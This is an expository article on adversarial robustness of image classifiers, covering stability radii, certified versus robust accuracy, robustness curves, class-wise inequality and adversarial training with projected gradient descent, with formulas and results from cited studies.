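# Robustness at Individual Data Points and Robustness over a Whole Dataset

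## What it means to be robust at a point and over a dataset

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "3" for a scanned digit. Robustness is its ability to keep its answers the same, or to keep them correct, when its inputs change. Researchers make claims about robustness both at single inputs and over whole datasets. A claim about a single input might be that no small change to a particular photograph changes its label. A claim about a dataset might be that 70% of a model's answers stay correct however an adversary alters the pictures within set limits. Researchers often support a dataset claim by testing the inputs one at a time and reporting the share that pass. Whether that share supports the claim depends on what each test established and which inputs the claim covers.

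### Classifiers, data and small changes

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. A learning algorithm sets the network's internal numbers using a training set, a collection of inputs with known labels. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, which holds labelled inputs that the algorithm never used. Two of the most common image collections are MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, and CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, trucks and automobiles. Researchers assume that training, test and future inputs all come from the same probability distribution, called the population. Nobody can inspect the population directly, and a test set is only a sample of it.

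A perturbation is a change to an input, and its size depends on how we measure distance. For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the $L_\infty$ distance between two versions is the largest change to any single value, while the Euclidean or $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A perturbation that changes every value by 20 levels has size 20 in $L_\infty$ and about 1,100 in $L_2$. A perturbation budget, the largest change that an adversary or the environment may make, is therefore hard to interpret without the distance measure and the pixel scale.

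Interest in robustness began with a security problem, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that a deliberate perturbation at test time could evade a trained classifier, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. Szegedy's group introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that the model gets wrong even though people cannot tell it apart from a legitimate one. Such perturbations take little computation to find, but random noise rarely causes these errors unless it is large. The definitions that follow therefore cover every input within a given distance, rather than a typical one.

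### Stability at one input

Take a trained classifier $f$ and hold it fixed; how a learning algorithm responds to changes in its training data is a separate matter. Write $d$ for the chosen distance and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. The classifier has point stability at an input $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon.$$

The stability radius is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that receives a different label:

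$$\rho(f,x)=\inf\{\,d(x,x') : f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

The classifier is stable at $x$ for every budget below $\rho$ and unstable for every budget above it. Many papers call this property pointwise robustness or local robustness.

Neither formula includes the correct label $y$, so a network that classifies a handwritten 3 as an 8 is stable at that input if it also classifies every nearby image as an 8. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong at a stable point stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

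Conversely, a classifier can be correct and confident on an input even though a very similar input gets a different label. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have a large margin at a point (the gap between its highest score and the next) and almost no training loss there, while its scores change very steeply nearby. Steep changes in the scores do not guarantee that the label changes, but Brau and colleagues show a case where it does. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image, and that margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 (presumably with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

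*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) gives a cleaner example. The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Suppose there are two classes and each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the input. As the training set grows, the classifier's accuracy approaches $1-2(0.05)(0.95)$, or 90.5%. But under mild conditions on the data, its stability radius shrinks towards zero, because mislabelled examples end up arbitrarily close to any input. A tiny perturbation can then change almost any of its predictions, including the correct ones.

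### Attacks and verifiers

Attacks can give upper bounds on the radius, and verifiers can give lower bounds. An attack searches the neighbourhood of $x$ for an input with a different label. If it finds one at distance $a$, the radius is at most $a$, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on that input. If it finds nothing, the search may just have missed one. A verifier takes the classifier, the input and the budget and tries to prove that no such input exists within the budget. It returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A complete verifier produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is unstable within the budget, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this task is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time can become impractical as networks get larger. Incomplete verifiers solve an easier, approximate version of the problem, so they are faster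 but return "unknown" more often.

The difference affects how researchers score these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules that award 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, give nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and deduct 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample. Because computers round numbers, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. This in effect enlarged the region under study, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the organisers might have to accept both results. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the permitted region. If the network's output meets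 its condition only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool keeps its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A certificate is a proof that a prediction cannot change within a given budget, or a statistical guarantee of this with a stated error probability; randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, yields the statistical sort. Some certificates need no search at all. Suppose a network's scores have a known Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that if the input moves by a Euclidean distance $t$, the list of scores moves by at most $Lt$. The gap between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt2\,Lt$. The top label therefore keeps its lead as long as $\sqrt2\,Lt$ is smaller than the margin, and

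$$c(x)=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

is a distance within which the label cannot change. With $L=1$ and a margin of 1.4, the certificate covers a radius of about 0.99. The true radius may be larger. For any valid certificate $c(x)$, and any successful attack at distance $a(x)$,

$$c(x)\le\rho(f,x)\le a(x).$$

### From single radii to a share of the data

A clear separation between the property of a point and the property of many points goes back to Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They objected to a habit of the time. Researchers would generate adversarial examples with one attack, train a network on them, and then use the same attack to show that the network had become more robust. Bastani and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on the attack. They began with the radius at each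 input, under the name pointwise robustness, and defined two statistics over the population $D$:

$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon\big],\qquad \mu(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\rho(f,x)\,\big|\,\rho(f,x)\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The first, adversarial frequency, is the share of inputs whose radius is at or below the budget. The second, adversarial severity, is the mean radius of those inputs alone, and a smaller value is worse because it means that failures lie closer to the original images. A network can fail often but only near the edge of the budget, or seldom but at a hair's breadth. In practice one estimates both statistics on a test set, by counting and averaging. (A radius exactly equal to the budget counts as a failure here, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as a success. For most data the difference is negligible.)

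Bastani and colleagues could not compute exact radii, so they approximated them. The networks they studied are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the scores are linear functions of the pixels inside each region. Their algorithm, an attack in the terms used above, searches only the region that contains $x$, using linear programming to find the closest input there that gets the second most likely label. Because it leaves most of the space unsearched, the estimated radius can be too large but never too small, and the measured frequency is a lower bound on the true one.

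Linear programming was a better attack than the standard one, Szegedy's method. With a budget of 20 levels in $L_\infty$, the adversarial frequency of an MNIST network was 1.32% when measured with Szegedy's method and 7.15% when measured with linear programming on the same test images. The researchers then fine-tuned the network for two rounds on the adversarial examples from Szegedy's method, adding them to the training set and continuing training at a lower learning rate. The frequency measured with Szegedy's method fell by a quarter, to 0.99%, but the frequency measured with linear programming fell only to 6.97%. Fine-tuning on the examples from linear programming instead brought that second figure down to 5.03%.

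On CIFAR-10, the same group tested a deeper network with an accuracy of 91.3%. Its adversarial frequency was 61.5%, meaning it was unstable on at least six in ten test images, and the unstable images had a mean radius of only 2.82 levels against a budget of 20. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 90.4%, adversarial frequency 59.6% and the mean radius 3.88. Bastani and colleagues concluded that large networks would need new techniques. These results are now ten years old and mainly of historical interest, but they still show that a network can classify most test images correctly and be unstable on many of them.

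### The classifier that always answers "cat"

Adversarial frequency measures whether a classifier's answers are stable, not whether they are correct. Suppose a classifier outputs $f(x)=\text{cat}$ for every input. No perturbation changes its answer, so its stability radius is infinite at every point and its adversarial frequency is zero at every budget. Its severity is undefined because there are no unstable inputs to average over. This classifier is perfect by any measure of stability alone, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, one of them cats, its accuracy is only 10%.

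Wang and colleagues observe that only a constant classifier can have a radius above some fixed minimum at every possible input. If the radius is at least $r$ everywhere, one can move in a straight line between any two images in steps shorter than $r$. No step can change the label, so all images have the same label. A useful classifier must have boundaries between its labels, and inputs close to a boundary have small radii. Wang and colleagues therefore require stability only around inputs that occur in the population. Global robustness, which means stability at every possible input, is workable only with a similar restriction, usually to inputs on which the classifier is confident.

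The word "global" can mislead readers of this literature because papers use it for properties that do not require stability everywhere. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) applies it to adversarial frequency and severity, which are averages over a population. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) use it in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* for robustness to changes in a population of inputs.

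The repair for the "cat" problem is to demand both properties of the same input. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and on which it is stable:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ f(x')=f(x)\text{ for every }x'\text{ with }d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\big].$$

At a budget of zero, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy. Wang and colleagues call robust accuracy "astuteness", and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) treats the two terms as synonyms. The classifier that always predicts "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10% on ten balanced classes at any budget.

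Reports sometimes give accuracy and the share of stable inputs as separate figures, and it is useful to know how far these pin down the combination. If a fraction $A$ of inputs is correct and a fraction $S$ is stable, then

$$A+S-1\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}\ \le\ \min(A,S).$$

For "cat", with $A=0.1$ and $S=1$, both ends equal 10%. The 2016 CIFAR-10 network had 91.3% accuracy but was stable on at most 38.5% of test images, so its robust accuracy on the test images was also at most 38.5%.

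### Certified accuracy

Since exact radii are seldom available, researchers report something they can compute. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate covers the budget:

$$\mathrm{CA}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ c(x)\ge\varepsilon\big].$$

If the certificates are valid, every input counted in certified accuracy also counts toward robust accuracy, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy over the same inputs. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, certificates cover 550 of those, and an attack breaks 250 others. Robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 65%. The other 100 correctly labeled images are undecided because they have no certificate and the attack did not break them.

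Many published figures for robust accuracy are the upper end of such a range. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best result on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million computer-generated images, and note that no certificates support it. They do not state the budget, so the figure cannot be compared with the numbers from 2016.

Invalid certificates can push certified accuracy above the robust accuracy it should bound from below. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a widely cited certifier by Leino and colleagues, which adds an extra output to the network that should have the highest score whenever the prediction is not stable. The program computed this output wrongly when two ordinary scores tied. In a toy network with its decision boundary at the input 0, both scores at that point are 0 and the true stability radius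 is 0, yet the program certified the point as stable at every budget. Brau and colleagues describe a more alarming demonstration by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, in which the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a budget of 1.58 although there were many adversarial examples within that distance.

Measuring certified accuracy also requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for the inputs a system receives in use. A certificate for a new photograph can guarantee that the answer is stable, but not that it is right. Only the accuracy measured on labelled data gives any indication of whether it is right.

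### Four claims about a dataset

Even when the definition of robustness requires correct predictions, "this model is robust on CIFAR-10" can mean four different things. The claim can be about a fixed sample, such as the 10,000 test images, about the population those images came from, or about a shifted population, such as photographs from a different kind of camera. It can also be about several predictions that an adversary attacks at once with a single change.

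For the fixed sample, guarantees at individual points are enough. Let the sample be $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and let the adversary replace each $x_i$ with an input $x_i'$ of its choice, within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$. The lowest accuracy that the adversary can force is

$$\min_{x'_1,\dots,x'_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i)=y_i\big]\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{x'_i}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(x'_i)=y_i\big],$$

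where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum moves inside the sum because the inputs are attacked separately: what the adversary does to one image places no limit on what it may do to the next. Each term on the right is 1 exactly when the classifier is correct and stable at $x_i$. If that holds at every point, all $n$ answers stay right under any attack within the budget. If it holds at 600 points out of 1,000, the strongest possible attack leaves exactly 600 right answers. No statistics enter into this, and it does not matter how anyone chose the sample. *Concave Certificates* (2026) expresses the same claim with a tolerance: a classifier is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-robust with respect to a sample if at most a fraction $\delta$ of its points have a wrongly labelled input within distance $\varepsilon$. Correctness and stability at every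 point is the case $\delta=0$.

The argument assumes that $y_i$ remains the right label for every input within the budget. Bastani and colleagues made this explicit by considering only perturbations too small to change how a person would classify the image. If the budget were large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, a classifier that still answered "3" would pass the test by misclassifying the image.

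The other three claims need more than this. A claim about the population requires an inference from checked inputs to unseen ones, which can fail if training made the classifier stable specifically at the checked inputs. A claim about a shifted population must also account for a change in the distribution, which can bring in inputs farther than $\varepsilon$ from anything in the sample or make hard cases more common. A claim about several predictions attacked at once must account for a constraint on the adversary, since one change has to damage all of them, as when a model labels every pixel of a single medical scan. The number of individually stable predictions is still a lower bound on the number that would survive, but this constraint means the true number may be much higher.

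## Averages that hide unstable points

On a fixed sample, the stability radii of the individual inputs determine how many answers an adversary can change at any given budget. But researchers usually summarize the radii in one number, such as the mean radius or the robust accuracy at a single budget, and readers cannot tell from it which inputs are weak or how weak they are.

Suppose two classifiers label the same ten inputs correctly. Classifier A has a radius of 0.3 at all ten. Classifier B has a radius of 0.1 at five of them and 0.9 at the other five. B's mean radius is 0.5 and A's is only 0.3, so B looks more robust. The robust accuracies give a different picture:

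| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

A is better when the adversary's budget is between 0.1 and 0.3, B is better between 0.3 and 0.9, and they tie at all other budgets. This comparison is for an adversary with the same budget at every input. An adversary that could pool its budget across inputs would use it on B's five weak points first.

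The mean and the table are closely related. Let $r(x,y)$ be the stability radius if the classifier labels $x$ correctly, and zero if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb E[r]=\int_0^\infty \mathrm{RA}(f,\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The mean radius is the area under the graph of robust accuracy against the budget. B keeps all its answers up to a budget of 0.1 and half of them from 0.1 to 0.9, so its mean radius is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. The mean therefore gives every budget equal weight, including budgets that no real adversary has and budgets large enough to change what the picture shows. In the extreme case, the classifier that always answers "cat" has an infinite mean radius, although it is right only about cats.

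### Robustness curves

One remedy is to report results for every perturbation size $\varepsilon$ as a graph. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines the robustness curve as the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within distance $\varepsilon$. This share equals one minus robust accuracy, so the curve starts at the classifier's ordinary error rate and never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows. The paper also defines a margin curve, which ignores the correct label and gives the share of inputs whose predicted label can change within distance $\varepsilon$. The margin curve starts at zero and is essentially the adversarial frequency of Bastani and colleagues plotted against $\varepsilon$.

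A robustness curve still depends on the distance measure. If the boundary between two classes is a straight line or a flat plane, switching from Euclidean to $L_\infty$ distance only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. If the boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change. Göpfert and colleagues placed a set of points at a Euclidean distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The Euclidean curve jumps from zero to one at a single budget, while the $L_\infty$ curve rises in steps because the same points lie at various $L_\infty$ distances from the parabola.

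Curves that cross, like those of A and B, also occur with real classifiers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, took five published networks with the same small architecture and attacked them on the CIFAR-10 test set. One had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which means that it learned from attacked versions of its training images. The third had minimised a "robust loss", a provable bound on the worst loss within a budget. The last two had learned with a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, in one case combined with adversarial training and in the other designed to work for several distance measures at once. The table gives the share of test images that each network got wrong under attack, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

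| Training method | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Boundary penalty with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Boundary penalty for several distances | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at the smallest budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so a paper that reported only one of them could recommend adversarial training or rank it last, depending on which budget it used.

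The errors come from attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true errors, and the difference between 91% and 92% in the last column is too small to rank the two networks. The reversal between adversarial training and the robust loss is much larger, from 5 points better to 19 points worse, but only certificates could prove it.

In theory, the order can change any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budgets in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower error at every budget on one list and the second has the lower error at every budget on the other. The proof puts the data on a line, with one class to the left and the other to the right, and uses two perfectly accurate classifiers with different cut-off points in the gap between the classes. The data points are spaced so that,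 as the budget grows, it becomes large enough to move a point across one cut-off and then a point across the other, which changes which classifier has the lower error each time.

Testing at one budget was nevertheless common. Risse and colleagues found that of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. Testing at a single budget also lets developers optimize for that budget. In networks trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the robustness curve bends upward at roughly that budget. Risse and colleagues read this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that training may have moved the boundaries only just beyond the tested distance.

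A curve does not show which budget matters, and that budget varies with the data. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest $L_\infty$ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a collection of German traffic signs. No classifier can be correct on both images of such a pair and stable at each for half the distance between them, because the image halfway between them can have only one label. This conflict begins at 0.035 (about 9/255) for the traffic signs and at 0.44 for MNIST. A budget of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable test on MNIST, but on the traffic signs any classifier is certain to fail it for some pairs.

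### A larger mean for a worse boundary

The mean radius can also be higher when the boundary is badly placed. If six inputs of one class are at position 0 on a line and four inputs of another class are at position 10, a boundary at 5 gives every input a radius of 5. Moving the boundary to 9 gives six inputs a radius of 9 and four a radius of 1, so the mean rises to 5.8 while the smallest radius falls to 1. The mean rises only because the boundary moved away from the larger class. With five inputs in each class, the mean is 5 wherever the boundary lies between them, even if it almost touches one class.

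*Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument with a drawing of two straight boundaries. The one with the larger mean radius passes closer to the nearest inputs, and the paper calls the other one more robust. That is right for small budgets but not always for larger ones. In the example on the line, the boundary at 5 keeps all ten answers at a budget of 3, while the boundary at 9 keeps six. At a budget of 7, the boundary at 9 still keeps six and the boundary at 5 keeps none.

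Their second objection is that the mean depends heavily on which images are in the test set. Some images are ambiguous, and even an ideal classifier would have a boundary near them, so a test set with many of them gives a low mean. The smallest radius in the test set has the same problem, since removing a single image can change it.

They propose to divide each radius by a measure of how easy the input is. The idea comes from two-class logistic regression, a model with a flat boundary that assigns the correct label a probability $p$. In this model the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, grow in proportion to the distance from the boundary. For a correctly classified input,

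$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{\|\beta\|}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $\|\beta\|$ is the length of the model's vector of weights. The radius divided by the log-odds is then $1/\|\beta\|$ at every such input, easy or hard, and an average of these ratios does not depend on which correctly classified inputs are in the sample. For other classifiers Giraudon and colleagues use the same ratio,

$$R_\nu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{r(x_i,y_i)}{g(\ell_i)},\qquad g(\ell)=-\log(e^{\ell}-1),$$

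where $\ell=-\log p$ is the usual training loss, so that $g(\ell)$ is the log-odds in another form.

To test the weighted score, Giraudon and colleagues drew 100 validation images, sorted them by loss and compared the easier 50 with the harder 50. The mean radii of the two halves differed by a factor of about 2.2 for LeNet5, a small network trained on MNIST, and about 2.6 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The weighted scores differed by factors of about 1.2 and 1.3, so they depended less on which images were sampled, although 100 images is a small test. The radii are also rough estimates, because the procedure tries only random directions, up to 5,000 at each distance, and the true radii may be much smaller.

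A more basic problem is that "difficulty" here means the classifier's own lack of confidence. If we double all the weights of a logistic regression, including its offset, the boundary and every radius stay the same, but the log-odds double and the score halves. So two classifiers that give the same answer to every input can have different scores. The weighting makes a score less sensitive to the choice of test images, but unlike a robustness curve, it does not show how many answers stay the same under any perturbation within a given budget.

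### Finding the weak inputs

Even a full curve shows only how many inputs are vulnerable at each budget, not which ones. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, compare this to estimating how many bugs a program has without locating any. They show two bird photographs from the same test set, both labeled correctly by a well-trained network. When they rotated the first photograph, the network labeled it an airplane at 6 degrees, a cat at 24 degrees, and a dog at 9 degrees in the opposite direction. It labeled the second a bird under all three rotations.

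Zhong and colleagues measured each image's "neighbour accuracy", the share of correct answers a classifier gave on the original and a random set of copies rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to three pixels. They called an image weak if this share fell below a threshold such as 75%. Weak images were concentrated near the boundaries between classes, and the weaker an image was, the more varied the labels its copies received. They could therefore look for weak images without knowing the correct label, by running the classifier on copies of a new image and measuring how much the answers disagreed. Because this method tests only a sample of possible copies, it cannot prove that an image is safe.

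Neighbour accuracy also distinguishes between points that point stability treats alike. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) considers one input for which the model gives the right label in 99% of the neighbourhood and another for which it does so in only 1%. Neither is stable, so both count as failures in robust accuracy. An adversary who can search the whole neighbourhood may find an error near either input, but random noise would rarely cause an error on the first and would almost always cause one on the second. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the images most vulnerable to noise tended to have muted colours and an object that resembled its background, while the most resistant tended to have bright objects that stood out.

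A few difficult images can account for much of a model's error on corrupted images. Giraudon and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with simulated rain, fog, compression and other defects, adding images from lowest to highest original loss. The error was zero on the easiest images, started to grow about halfway through the set, and rose much faster over roughly the last fifth.

### Unequal robustness between classes

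Some classes have a larger share of vulnerable inputs than others. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for both. Under attack, the network classified 71.9% of ships correctly but 21.2% of cats, although the dataset contains equal numbers of each.

They also compared the average with the worst class on several datasets, this time using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

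| Dataset | Average, no attack | Worst class, no attack | Average, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 65.4% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5% | 20.0% | 22.2% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | 92.7% | 87.2% | 47.3% | 31.9% |

Part of the inequality exists before any attack, because some classes are harder to recognise. The attack widens the accuracy gap between the average and the worst class from 18 to 28 points on CIFAR-10, and from 6 to 15 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the gap shrinks, but only because the worst class's accuracy can barely fall any further. With 100 test images per class, an accuracy of 1% means that only one image is still classified correctly under attack.

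Zhi and colleagues attribute the inequality to similarity between classes. In the internal representation of an ordinary ResNet-18, cats lie close to dogs, deer and birds, and far from automobiles and trucks. An untargeted attack only has to produce some wrong label, so it pushes each image over the nearest boundary. Under attack, the network mostly confused the animals with one another. The explanation fits this pattern of errors, but the evidence is correlational, and the representation is shown in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances between classes.

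Robustness to random noise also differs between classes. Han and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was much more robust on frogs than on airplanes, and that a smaller network on Fashion-MNIST was more robust on sandals than on pullovers.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed a robustness score for each image class on 22 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models trained to resist attacks. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, cats had the lowest score in 13 and dogs in the other four. Automobiles had the highest score in ten, horses in five and trucks in two. The networks were trained with many different methods, so their similar results support the view that the data cause much of the inequality between classes. One network, Augustin2020, had an average score of 0.49, but it scored 0.65 on automobiles and 0.22 on cats.

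The units of these scores need care. For each input the score is

$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\{\,p_{\text{correct}}-p_{\text{best other}},\,0\,\},$$

where the two terms are the network's outputs for the correct label and its strongest rival, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shah and colleagues describe it as a certified lower bound on the Euclidean stability radius. That cannot be true of every network, because the formula uses only the outputs at the input itself and contains no limit on how steeply they change nearby. With the common softmax rescaling, multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant leaves every label and radius unchanged but pushes the supposed bound towards 1.25 for every correct answer. The leaderboard offers a check as well. Augustin2020 and another network, Wu2020, have nearly the same accuracy under attack, 72.9% and 73.7%, yet their average scores are 0.49 and 0.11.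 The scores are safer to read as measures of confidence in the correct label. Their ranking of the classes still agrees with the attacks of Zhi and colleagues, in which cats also did badly.

Shah and colleagues also report that networks with higher average scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their table allows a different reading, because a network that averages about 0.1 has little room for a large gap. The paper gives each network's Gini coefficient, a relative measure of inequality where 0 means perfect equality. It ranges from 0.11 to 0.14 for the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest average scores, and from 0.19 to 0.33 for the five with the lowest. The worst class scores higher in the first group, with at least 0.22 in every network, compared with less than 0.05 in every network of the second.

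The same paper reports two networks for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, whose average scores are 0.36 and 0.28 but whose worst class scores 0.000. An input scores zero whenever the network labels it wrongly, so these networks got almost nothing right in that class even without an attack. The test set has only 50 images per class, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy estimates tends to be too low, but the results still show that a network can have a positive average while failing almost completely on one class.

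### The same accuracy with different answers

An average can also stay level while the individual results beneath it change. Zhi and colleagues tried to help the weak classes by changing the training objective. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss under attack. Their method minimises

$$\text{mean class loss}+\sqrt{\eta\cdot\text{variance of the class losses}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant, so that a class with an unusually high loss gets more weight. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack went from 47.01% to 46.57%, while accuracy on the worst class rose from 18.8% to 32.3%.

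The two averages differ by 44 images out of 10,000, but the outcome must have changed for at least 314 images (3.1%). The class that had been at 18.8% rose to 32.3% or more, so at least 135 more of its 1,000 images survived the attack. For the total to fall by 44, at least 179 images in other classes must have gone from surviving to failing.

The same arithmetic applies to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. Engineers often compress such a model by storing its internal numbers with less precision, and then compare its accuracy before and after. Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this comparison can miss many changes, because some right answers become wrong while some wrong answers become right. They called these changes "flips". If a fraction $a$ of all answers goes from right to wrong and a fraction $b$ from wrong to right, then

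$$\text{change in accuracy}=b-a,\qquad \text{share of flips}=a+b.$$

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its compressed version gets 60 of those wrong but 55 of the others right. Accuracy drops from 80% to 79.5%, but 11.5% of the answers have flipped between right and wrong. The same two accuracies could occur with anywhere from 0.5% to 40.5% of answers flipping. These figures don't count answers that change from one wrong option to another.

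Answers flip on questions where the model's top options scored almost equally. If compression shifts each option's score by at most $\delta$, it can change an answer only where the best option led the next by $2\delta$ or less. If the model gets about half of these questions right both before and after compression, gains and losses nearly cancel and accuracy barely changes, however many answers flip.

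Compression changes the classifier but not the question, so a flipped answer shows that two models disagree. Rewording a question without changing its meaning alters the input instead. If a fixed model, run without randomness, then gives a different answer, that question is an unstable point. The share of questions whose answers change is therefore a lower bound on the share of unstable points, provided that the budget consists of rewordings that preserve meaning. Comparing accuracy before and after the rewording gives a weaker bound, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong.

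## Image classifiers stable on their training data but not on new images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports a CIFAR-10 network that stayed correct under attack on 93% of its training images but only 44% of new test images. Its developers had used adversarial training, the most common way to make a network robust. Such a gap can open because of how this method works.

### How adversarial training works

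Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. Adversarial training does the same with the most harmful perturbed copy of each image that it can find. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(s_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

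Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $s_\theta$ its scores, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The inner maximum is the largest loss an adversary can cause at one training image. The outer minimum is the smallest sum of these losses over all choices of weights.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss, and moves the value a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. Any value that has moved farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit:

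$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(s_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big).$$

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 levels out of 255. They searched for a perturbation in ten steps of 2 levels each, enough for a pixel value to cross the whole permitted range from $-8$ to $+8$. The training algorithm then holds the perturbed images fixed and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on them. It repeats both stages on the next batch of 128 images, searching again because a perturbation that causes an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. A full run takes 200 epochs, or passes through the training set.

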